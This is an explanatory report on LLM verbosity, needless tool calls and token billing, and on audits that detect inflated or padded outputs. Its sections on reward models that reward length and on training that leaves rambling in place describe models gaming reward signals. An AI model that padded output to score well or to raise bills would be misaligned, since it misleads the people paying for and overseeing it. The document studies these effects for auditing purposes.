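The visible answer is usually a small part of the bill, but a longer answer also takes more time to read. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. The set consists of 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 messages too vague to answer, such as a row of dots.

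For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was correct and clear, then counted how many more characters each model used. The shortest answer to "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" is "Jupiter". GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, gave only that answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro added the planet's diameter and other facts.

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each of the three categories. Among 76 models available at the end of 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, at 23 characters. GPT-5.2 scored 87, and 90 with reasoning turned on, so reasoning hardly lengthened the visible reply. It used 190 unnecessary characters on the vague messages but 21 on the requests for code. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but they varied widely.

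At about four characters per token and $20 per million tokens, 87 extra characters per answer add 44 cents to the cost of a thousand answers. Three thousand unnecessary reasoning tokens per answer would add $60.

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a wrong one-word answer gets a perfect score. Its prompts were easy enough that this probably doesn't matter much. The method would be harder to apply to strategy memos, which have no agreed length.

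### Tool calls that change nothing

A buyer can test whether a tool call was needed by running each task with and without the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for web search, and also let each model decide whether to search. In one test, the models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, and an AI judge scored the facts.

Without searching, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave poor or middling answers to 350 of these 500 requests. Search improved 154 of those answers (44%) but made 48 of the 150 good answers (32%) worse. Overall, 58% of answers stayed in the same scoring band.

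| | Score without search | Score with search every time | Score when the model decides | Share of requests it searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B did better when it had to search every time, so it was searching too little. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the requests, and its average score was the same as without search. Taking the better of its two answers to each request, with and without search, would have raised its score to 0.94. That figure relies on hindsight, as the best stopping points do.

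Other studies gave models tools for tasks that didn't require them. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included 750 easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France, that models can mostly do unaided. The small model Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on these tasks, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

Telling a model to make fewer tool calls removes useful calls too. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed their behavior. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls, including on hard tasks that the models could almost never do without a tool. For each call per task removed, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception and lost almost no accuracy.

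Asking the models to think first about whether they needed a tool removed some needless calls. But it also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described tool calls instead of making them.

Sun and colleagues had more success with a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether it needs a tool. They then started the model's reply with a sentence saying that it would or wouldn't use one. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. A host running an open-weight model could do the same, but someone buying a closed model through an API could not.

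Models differ widely in how readily they call tools. Another study called *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models and found that they usually called a tool when they should have, but often also called one when they shouldn't have. For example, a model asked to play music on Spotify made the call without knowing which song the user wanted. Overall, they made the right decision 55% to 70% of the time.

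*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models and found that most didn't call tools when a task didn't require any. The Llama-3.1 models called them every time. On these tasks, Llama-3.1-70B and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B differed in accuracy by 89 percentage points. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model makes unnecessary tool calls just because other models do.

### Needless calls in longer jobs

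Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of research questions that require several tools. A judge model looked for tool calls that the agent could have left out or merged with another without losing evidence for its answer. It found at least one in 82.8% of the attempts, and classed 68% of all calls as removable.

Some of these calls repeated earlier ones almost exactly. Others rechecked a result the agent had already confirmed, or split one search into several. But some calls look unnecessary only in hindsight. The agent may have had good reason to try a search that found nothing.

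Ye and colleagues provided stronger evidence by training models of three sizes, each with a low and a high effort setting, to make fewer tool calls. In five of the six cases, the trained model made fewer calls on GAIA and solved more questions than the original. In the sixth, it solved as many with 58.6% fewer calls. However, the training may have improved the models in other ways. On four other sets of questions, the middle-sized model made fewer calls but also got fewer answers right.

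A deployer usually can't retrain the model but can remove a tool. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) scores how useful each call was and adds up the scores for each tool. On a set of software problems, these totals predicted whether removing a tool would affect the agent's accuracy, so it makes sense to test removing low-scoring tools first.

### How calls compound

Because an agent rereads earlier results at every step, a needless call keeps adding to the bill. If the agent starts with *c* tokens of context and each call adds *k* more, *n* calls together read

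*nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 added per call, ten calls read 190,000 tokens and twenty read 580,000. Doubling the number of calls triples the reading. Removing one call from a run of twenty saves 48,000 tokens.

Caching makes the rereading much cheaper. The table uses the same Claude Opus 5.5 prices as before and leaves out the cost of output.

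| Calls | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Rereading as a share of the cached cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.76 | $0.17 | 19% |
| 20 | 580,000 | $2.32 | $0.35 | 31% |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | $43.60 | $3.18 | 67% |

With caching, twenty calls cost only twice as much as ten, so the compounding hardly shows in a short job, but it returns in a long one. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured real runs and found that rereading's share of the cost grew with the length of the context, from 13% to 53% in one set and from 30% to 73% in another. The caching discount also depends on staying with one model. An agent that switches models partway through must pay for the new one to read everything from the beginning (*TurnCost*, 2026).

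Output can cost more than rereading. In Smékal's runs, output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, so shortening the input would have saved relatively little.

Cutting tokens can raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a case in which removing 38.4% of the text returned by tools increased the cost by 6.8%. The agent took extra steps to identify and reread the missing text. A buyer should therefore test a change by running the same tasks and comparing the final bills, rather than the number of tokens removed.

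The deployer's software can matter as much as the model. In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) ran 22 business tasks on six models, first with their company Writer's old agent program and then with its new one. The average cost per task fell from $0.21 to $0.12, while the quality score rose from 0.78 to 0.81, too small a change to be meaningful with so few tasks. Writer sells the new program and chose its own old one for comparison, so other deployers may save less. But the models and prices stayed the same, so the old program caused the extra cost.

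### How much the same task varies

An agent's costs differ considerably from run to run, even when the task and setup stay the same. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated coding tasks ten times and found that the most expensive run typically used 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), one agent took from 7 to 18 steps on the same task.

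Smékal's measure of the spread is easier to use in planning a test. About two thirds of the runs of a task cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. With that much variation, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much. The other two studies found similar gaps with different models.

When Bai and colleagues ranked each task's four runs by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the costly runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. This doesn't prove that the extra work was useless, because an agent that has gone wrong will both spend more and fail more often, just as models write more when an attempt is going badly.

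A test that counted only successful runs would miss the extra tokens that models can use on tasks they fail to solve, so failed tasks deserve separate analysis. Bai and colleagues identified 230 tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that none did. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, whereas Kimi K2 used about two million more.

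A wider spread means a buyer needs more runs. With Smékal's variation, an 80% chance of detecting a real change requires roughly the following numbers of runs.

| True change in cost | Runs needed under each setting |
|---|---|
| 10% increase | 150 |
| 30% increase | 20 |
| Doubling | 4 |

At 12 cents a run, checking for a 10% increase would cost about $35 and checking for a 30% increase about $5. The buyer can spread the runs over many tasks, as long as each task is run the same number of times under both settings. A 10% saving would cover the cost of the $35 test once the buyer had spent about $350 on similar work.

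## Separating the effect of price from the effect of training

A buyer who finds that half of a model's reasoning was unnecessary still doesn't know why the model wrote so much. The provider earned money from the extra tokens, but common training methods can make a model long-winded even when nobody pays by the token. If training is the only cause, switching to another way of paying won't change the length of the output.

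### Judges who like long answers

Developers often train chat models by having a person or an AI model compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how likely a judge is to prefer it. They then train the chat model to write answers that score highly. If the judges picked the longer answer more often, perhaps because it covered more, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. The chat model then writes longer answers whether or not the extra text helps. Borisov and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found this preference for length in reward models.

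Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model unbiased by length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored correct answers lower when they were padded. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and had overcorrected.

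Measurements of AI judges conflict more sharply. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired answers that human experts have also compared. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one about 2.8 times as long as the other. A fair judge would call each pair a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs where it chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. All five of Soumik's judges also appear in the larger study.

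| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Since the judges are the same, the disagreement must come from the methods. Real answers differ in quality as well as length, so if the longer answers on MT-Bench were often worse, a judge that favors length could still show no correlation. Soumik's pairs isolate length, which makes them the better evidence about padding. But there are only 50 of them, and Claude's score reflects a margin of six. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of instructions and switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the bias has gone.

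Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off partway. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o didn't favour length in the other test, so this result suggests that they can distinguish a fuller answer from a padded one. A developer who uses Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge has more reason to worry that it will reward padding.

This bias mostly concerns the visible answer, which is usually a small part of the bill. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal et al., 2026) describes how the French company Mistral trained a family of small open-weight models. Mistral removes the reasoning from the reasoning models' responses before a reward model compares them, so the reward model cannot directly reward longer reasoning.

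### When only the final answer counts

Reasoning gets long in a different part of training. The developer gives the model problems with known answers, and a program awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that earned a 1. A correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 20,000, and needless tool calls don't reduce it.

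Zhai, Yan and colleagues argue in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) that this makes overthinking inevitable. They first measured overthinking in four open-weight models on school and competition mathematics. Like Guan and colleagues, they cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer. They counted every step after the first correct answer as redundant.

Across 1,880 correct responses, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the model and the problems. On the hardest level of competition problems, it was still 46% to 85%. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the model typically needed only its first step.

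These percentages, like those of Guan and colleagues, rely on hindsight, so they probably overstate what a buyer could save. A model may also be able to solve an easy problem without writing anything. When the researchers gave the same cut-off reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. For Alibaba's Qwen3 on competition problems, it fell from 91% to 31%, so the text evidently lacked much of what Qwen3 needed for those answers.

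To explain the waste, Zhai and colleagues use a simple mathematical model. A problem requires *K* successful steps. At each point the AI can try to advance, which succeeds with probability *p*, or it can idle, for example by restating what it has done, or it can stop and answer. It earns a reward of 1 if it has made at least *K* successful steps when it stops, and 0 otherwise. If *T* is the total number of steps, training maximises

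(average reward) − *λ* × (average *T*),

where *λ* is the price of a step. Rewarding only the final answer means setting *λ* to zero. Theorem 1 states that in this case no strategy with a finite average length is optimal.

Suppose one success is enough and each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is then 75% with two attempts and 99.9% with ten. Another attempt always helps a little, so without a price on attempts the AI has no reason to stop. With a price of 0.01 per attempt, it should stop after six, because a seventh would raise the chance of success by less than 0.8 percentage points.

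However, this reasoning works only if the AI can't tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Zhai and colleagues let it choose each action based on everything that has happened so far. If that includes its successes, it can stop at the *K*th one. It then always earns the full reward, after *K*/*p* steps on average, which is two steps in the example. No strategy can do better, and this one has a finite average length, so the theorem is false as stated. The proof itself relies on a strategy that keeps trying until it has *K* successes.

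A weaker claim still holds. When an AI recognises a correct solution, continuing neither helps nor hurts it, so training leaves any habit of rambling in place. When it is unsure, checking again helps, though less each time. Real models are somewhere between the two. They can confirm that a number solves an equation more easily than that a long proof has no gap.

The mathematical model also assumes that extra steps never do harm. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines responses in which a language model reached the right answer, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Even training that rewards only correctness discourages some overthinking, because these responses receive no reward.

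### A formula that goes easy on long mistakes

The arithmetic of training can also affect length. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several responses to the same question. Each response gets an "advantage", which is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if below. Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

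Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, noticed that the formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so that

push on each token = advantage / number of tokens.

When an answer's advantage is divided by its length, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.002 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only −0.0002 if it has 5,000. Training therefore discourages the longer mistake only a tenth as strongly per token. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, so the overall effect on length depends on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that on a hard set of questions the pressure towards longer responses lasts until the model can solve most of them.

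Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in popular open-source code for an older training method, PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, in which every piece of text has the same length and the division keeps the numbers stable. If so, some models' answers grew longer because of a coding habit, not to raise revenue. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division, which stopped wrong answers from growing longer without reducing the model's accuracy.

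Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses, as the explanation predicts. But in a small test in *R²PO* (2026), GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school problems only from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the opposing pushes roughly balance in GRPO but make responses shorter in GSPO, a related method. The division may explain why wrong answers grew in particular training runs, but on these figures its effect is too small to explain why one model uses several times as many tokens as another.

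### What it costs to make a model brief

If length is a by-product of training, developers could in principle train models to write shorter responses. Lee and colleagues tried a simple method on a small open-weight Nvidia model. They gave every correct response a brevity bonus, which was 0.2 for the shortest in the group and 0.1 for one twice as long. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two years of the AIME competition and on average across all four problem sets tested.

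| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |

The bonus lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 3.3 points and left the average almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to fewer successful corrections, since a shorter response leaves the model less room to find its mistakes. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points could be chance. Still, this result would give a developer reason to hesitate before penalising length.

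The highest average, 59.5%, came from combining Dr. GRPO with a method that penalises only the stretches of reasoning that lead to a wrong answer. In its correct responses, which were not especially short, that model detected and resolved more contradictions, and a buyer may well want to pay for that work.

Mistral's researchers found a similar trade-off when they added long examples of reasoning to a chat model's training data. Scores in science and mathematics rose, but the model also began to reflect excessively, talk to itself and backtrack, which the researchers considered undesirable in a chat model. They think the difference in verbosity between their chat models and Qwen3 probably comes from an extra stage of reasoning training that Alibaba used and they did not.

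### What a price effect would look like

Showing that training makes models long-winded does not rule out price as a cause, because the developer chooses the training. A company could pick a method that produces long reasoning partly because long reasoning brings in more revenue. Separating the two effects requires comparing cases where the incentive changes but the training stays the same, or where developers with different incentives train similar models.

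| Comparison | If token revenue drives length | If training methods drive length |
|---|---|---|
| Models sold by the token and models given away | Models sold by the token are longer | Length varies with the training method |
| The same weights run by different hosts | Longer where the host bills by the token | About the same everywhere |
| A product that moves from flat to metered billing | Longer after the move | Unchanged until the developer retrains the model |

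Nous Research made a version of the first comparison in mid-2025. It gave open-weight and closed models five trivial knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a few logic puzzles, and ran each question five times per model. The open-weight models used about three times as many tokens as the closed models on the knowledge questions, and less than twice as many on the mathematics and logic. On questions such as the capital of Australia, Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many tokens as the most concise closed models. Over successive versions, closed models had come to use fewer tokens, while DeepSeek and Qwen models had come to use more.

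This is the opposite of what the price explanation predicts. Nous Research counted the tokens that providers billed, so if closed providers overstated their counts, their models' outputs would have looked longer than they were, but they still measured shorter.

On a problem about apple trees, OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-120b used an average of 268 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,104 for DeepSeek's R1. The OpenAI model wrote in clipped phrases and rarely rechecked a result. OpenAI's paid model o4-mini was similarly brief on mathematics. In this case, length varied with the company that trained the model rather than with whether the model was free.

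None of the study's models is current, and about 20 questions cannot represent what businesses ask. The incentives of its two groups also differ less than the labels "open" and "closed" suggest. DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models but also sell access by the token, so they too earn more from longer output. OpenAI and Anthropic have many subscribers who pay a flat monthly price, and every extra token those subscribers use costs the companies money. Their closed models may be concise partly for this reason, which would also be an effect of price.

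More recent figures do not show a steady pattern either. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, used 140 million tokens on tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, more than any other model tested by then, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that a later model, Kimi K3, used 21% fewer output tokens on its tests than its predecessor, K2.6. Moonshot had raised the price of output from $4 to $15 per million tokens between the two models.

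On longer office tasks, output increased instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 wrote 120,000 output tokens per task over 83 turns, compared with 42,000 tokens over 54 turns for K2.6. At list prices, the output for one task rose from about 17 cents to $1.80. That increase alone could easily lead a buyer to suspect padding, even though a seller could advertise the 21% saving. Neither figure is enough to establish a motive, because K3 is almost three times the size of K2.6 and the extra turns may have improved the work. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now includes output tokens per task for current models, so buyers can update the comparison themselves.

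### Holding the model fixed

Comparing hosts of one open-weight model would be a cleaner test, because the training is identical. A buyer can download the weights and run a private copy, which earns nobody any token revenue. The buyer then sends the same tasks to the private copy and to several hosts, with the same instructions, effort setting and output limit. With the variation Smékal found, about 150 runs on the private copy and on each host would usually reveal a 10% difference.

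Longer output from one host could have several causes. The host may run a compressed version of the weights, choose words with a different degree of randomness or format the request differently, and any of these could lengthen the output by accident. It could also add hidden instructions. The evidence for a price effect would be much stronger if hosts that charge by the token produced longer output than the private copy, while hosts that rent out machines by the hour matched it. Even then, the result would show only how the hosts behave, because the developer's own choices are already built into the weights that everybody runs.

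If a company that controls both the model and the price switches from flat to metered billing, researchers could test whether its model's output gets longer. The comparison could follow the Copenhagen study of doctors' fees. Researchers would run a fixed set of tasks on the product before and after the switch, and run the same tasks on a similar product whose billing stayed the same. The tasks need to be fixed because customers who start paying by the token may ask for less, which would hide any lengthening by the provider.

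The researcher would also have to record the model version and default settings, because a company that changes its billing may launch a new model in the same week, and then nobody can tell which change lengthened the answers. Some effects of a billing change may also take time to appear. A provider can change a default setting overnight, but a change in training reaches customers only with a later model. American doctors took several years to respond fully to higher Medicare fees, so finding no change in the first month would be weak evidence about the long run.

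### Neglect or intent

AI companies offer effort settings and promote new models as using fewer tokens, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate padding. In tests by Artificial Analysis that Willison quotes, Google's September 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite used 24% and 50% fewer output tokens in reasoning mode than their predecessors. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) describes developers as pushing for cost savings as much as for intelligence.

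A developer can profit from a problem without having planned it. For example, a team might learn of two faults in the same week. One makes the model repeat itself until it hits the output limit, which infuriates customers. The other makes it check correct answers more often than necessary, which adds 20% to the average bill but draws few complaints. The team sensibly fixes the first fault, but it may never fix the second, because doing so would take staff time and reduce revenue. The incentive would then have affected the length of the output even though nobody decided to pad it.

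Mistral addressed the first kind of fault in training. When one of two responses ran into an endless loop, that response automatically counted as the loser. An endless loop is useless to the buyer and wastes the seller's computing, so both want to prevent it. But a seller with idle chips gains from moderate overchecking, and a buyer may not notice it.

Neglect is easier to show when the problem is easy to fix. Removing the division by length from GRPO is a small change to the code, and average accuracy rose slightly when Lee and colleagues tested it. A developer who knew that the division was making its model's wrong answers longer and left it in would have little excuse. Failing to add a general penalty on length is weaker evidence of neglect, because such a penalty can remove useful checks. A developer who keeps reasoning long because every shorter version solves fewer problems has made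 a judgement about quality, even if some buyers would have preferred a cheaper version.

If developers neglect faults that earn them money, they should reduce unnecessary reasoning sooner in products sold by subscription, where they pay for the extra tokens, than in products sold by the token, where the customer pays. One could test this by comparing how quickly a company that sells the same model both ways reduces it in each product. A lower default effort in the subscription product would fit this explanation, but it could also mean that people chatting with a model want quicker replies than programmers do.

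Proving intent would probably require evidence from inside a company, such as a training plan with a target for tokens per answer or an engineer's account of managers rejecting a fix because it would reduce revenue. None of the training papers and company statements discussed so far contains such evidence. *Ministral 3* comes closest, because in it a developer's own staff discuss why their models are more or less verbose, but they mention only training. That is weak evidence that revenue played no part, because a company that had considered revenue would be unlikely to say so in a technical paper.

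## Checking whether the billed tokens were real and necessary

A buyer can dispute a bill by showing that the model never produced some of the tokens or that the task didn't need them, without proving what the provider intended. Both are hard to show. Even a buyer who can read all of the output may not know how many tokens the model produced, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

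### One word, two tokens or four

A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points out that a dishonest host could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The buyer would see the same word but pay twice as much for it.

In the paper's model, the host's profit on an answer is

profit = (price × tokens reported) − (cost × tokens produced).

A provider that reports more tokens than it generated raises its revenue without raising its costs, so misreporting is more profitable than padding. At the illustrative price of $15 and cost of $6 per million tokens used earlier, the provider makes $9 on a million padded tokens and $15 on a million invented ones. The text, which is all the buyer cares about, is unchanged, so the buyer can't detect the misreporting by reading the answer.

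Competition on listed prices can make the problem worse. Suppose an honest host charges $20 per million output tokens for an open-weight model, so a 3,000-token answer costs 6 cents. A dishonest host lists the same model at $15 but reports 4,000 tokens for the same answer, also charging 6 cents. Customers who compare price lists choose the dishonest host, which earns as much per answer as its rival and sells more answers. It could list a price below the cost of producing a token and still make a profit.

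A buyer who has the model's tokenizer can count the tokens in the visible text. That count is usually right, but models occasionally split a word in an unusual way, which gives a dishonest host an excuse to report a higher count. To see how much a host could overreport with this excuse, the researchers imagined one that had to publish how likely the model was to choose each token. Buyers could then reject any split the model would not have produced.

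The paper proves that finding the longest believable split of a text into tokens is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, but a dishonest host can overcharge without finding it. In tests with a small Llama model, a simple method let a host overcharge by 11.2% when the model chose each token from the most likely ones making up 99% of the probability. The overcharge fell to 1.8% at a cut-off of 95% and to 0.28% at 90%. The tests also used the high randomness people choose for creative writing, which makes odd splits more believable. Publishing the probabilities would therefore leave little room for overcharging on most business tasks, though developers have reasons to keep them secret.

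### Charging by the character

The paper's main proposal is to change the pricing so that hosts can't earn more by misreporting tokens. If a host adds up a separate price for each token, "Damascus" must cost the same however the host splits it. Otherwise, the host will report the most expensive split. Since the word can be split into eight single letters, every token must cost as much as its characters would separately. The bill then depends only on the characters in the text. If all characters have the same price, the host is charging by the character.

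The theorem covers only schemes that price tokens one by one and add up the prices. A host that charged a flat fee for the whole answer would also gain nothing by splitting the text into tokens differently.

The host converts a per-token price to a per-character price by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters. The host's costs still depend on tokens, so it earns more on some answers than on others. In a test with the small Llama model, a host that had earned a 20% margin under token pricing kept the same average margin under character pricing and made a profit on 92.4% of answers.

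The losses fell mostly on answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English. Speakers of these languages now pay for more tokens, and a plain-language summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* describes partly correcting this unfairness as a side benefit of the new price. A host could undo the correction by setting different prices for different characters, which the theorem allows. If Anthropic had charged by the character, its new tokenizer would not by itself have raised the cost of a document, since the number of characters stayed the same.

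The paper acknowledges that charging per character still gives the host a motive to write more characters. Answering "Damascus, the capital of Syria" instead of "Damascus" uses 30 characters rather than eight and would earn the host almost four times as much. Charging per character also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because a buyer who can't see the text can't count its characters either.

### Auditing reasoning the buyer cannot read

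Researchers have proposed ways to audit hidden reasoning without publishing it. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an audit in which a trusted third party checks how many reasoning tokens there were and whether they were relevant to the answer.

To let an auditor check the number of tokens billed, the provider converts each reasoning token, and each block of several hundred tokens, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then runs the embeddings through a hash function, which turns data into a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The provider combines these codes in pairs until one remains, and gives it to the auditor. The auditor asks for the embeddings of a few tokens and recalculates the final code from them and the neighbouring codes. If the result doesn't match the code the provider gave, the provider has changed its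 record.

A provider could still fill the record with meaningless text, so the auditor uses two small neural networks. One checks whether the sampled tokens belong in their block, and the other checks whether the block is relevant to the answer. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and checks more if those fail. If the record still fails after the auditor has checked every block, the buyer can ask the provider to show the actual reasoning.

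CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated records, but only when the provider had added three invented tokens for every real one. In the coding session from the first section, that would mean billing for 54,000 reasoning tokens instead of 13,500. At 10% inflation, CoIn detected 40.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less to gain from such small inflation. It would add only 2.7 cents to the session's bill, but $27,000 over a million such sessions.

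Honest providers can also fail the audit. Tested separately, the two networks wrongly rejected 12% and 17% of genuine samples, partly because real reasoning contains dead ends. Sun and colleagues showed a language model some genuine blocks that the network had rejected as irrelevant, and the model also judged 36.7% of them irrelevant. An honest provider gets more chances because the auditor goes on to check other blocks, but if it fails them all, it may have to reveal reasoning it wanted to keep from competitors.

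CoIn also requires the provider to produce embeddings and codes for every answer that a buyer might want to audit. Wang and colleagues designed PALACE to need less from the provider, which releases one set of prompts with its model's full reasoning and answers. The auditor trains a small language model on this set to estimate the length of the reasoning from the prompt and answer alone. A buyer can then compare the estimate with the billed count without the provider's help.

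The table shows how accurate PALACE was with its smallest Qwen model.

| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true length | Error in the total for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 7% |
| Medicine | 60% | 17% |
| Programming | 58% | 8% |

For a single programming answer, the estimate is off by more than a third about four times in ten, so a buyer could not use it to dispute one charge. Over many answers the errors partly cancel out, so a buyer might notice if a provider overstated its programming tokens by 30% for a month, but would not notice a 5% overstatement.

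PALACE learns what is normal for a model, which may include padding. If the model repeats itself in the provider's examples, PALACE will count the same repetition as normal in every bill.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that audits of this kind are unreliable when the provider supplies the evidence. They recommend using evidence the provider doesn't control, such as results from a third party that repeats the computation.

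### When the tokens are real but needless

Even a perfect token count would not reveal padding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested how far a provider could go in padding answers. They ran four open-weight models on their own machines and covertly lengthened the models' answers to 500 multiple-choice science questions in five ways.

On average, every method made every model's answers more than ten times as long. Accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average, but in the worst case it dropped from 83.0% to 67.6%. Some of the longer answers would have looked odd to a customer. An AI judge rated 98.5% of the ordinary answers as natural, compared with 25% to 97% of the lengthened ones, depending on the method.

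The increases are so large partly because the ordinary answers were short. The researchers stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, so the model with the largest increase, 720-fold, must have averaged fewer than six tokens per ordinary answer. A software fix that already takes thousands of tokens could hardly grow tenfold without the customer noticing. The experiment is good evidence that a provider can lengthen short answers without making them wrong, but it doesn't show how much padding would go unnoticed in longer work.

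Chen and colleagues also devised an audit for services whose inner workings the buyer can't see. The auditor sends each of 20 questions in two separate requests and, in one of them, also asks the model to show its reasoning. A model normally writes much more when asked to do this, but only a little more if the provider has already lengthened its answers. The researchers traced this to the chance that the model ends its answer at any given point. That chance falls sharply when a provider first lengthens the output and hardly falls further with more lengthening.

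A question scores 0 if the answer grows by more than about 60%, 1 if it grows by less, and 2 if it doesn't grow at all. The auditor adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if they come to 3 or more. One answer that doesn't grow and another that grows by 50% are enough to flag the service, even if the other 18 questions score 0.

On the four open-weight models, the audit caught an average of 85.1% of the dishonest set-ups, in which providers lengthened anywhere from a few answers to all of them. It wrongly flagged an average of less than 2% of the honest set-ups. For one model, though, the false alarm rate rose to 7.3% when the researchers added the harmless instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

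They then audited 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI models, and flagged seven.

| Model the service advertised | Services | Flagged | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 1 | 0, 3 |
| Codex auto-review | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues do not treat the flags as proof, because outsiders don't know how the services are set up. A service might add an instruction to explain answers carefully because its customers like that, and the audit would still count the longer answers as inflation.

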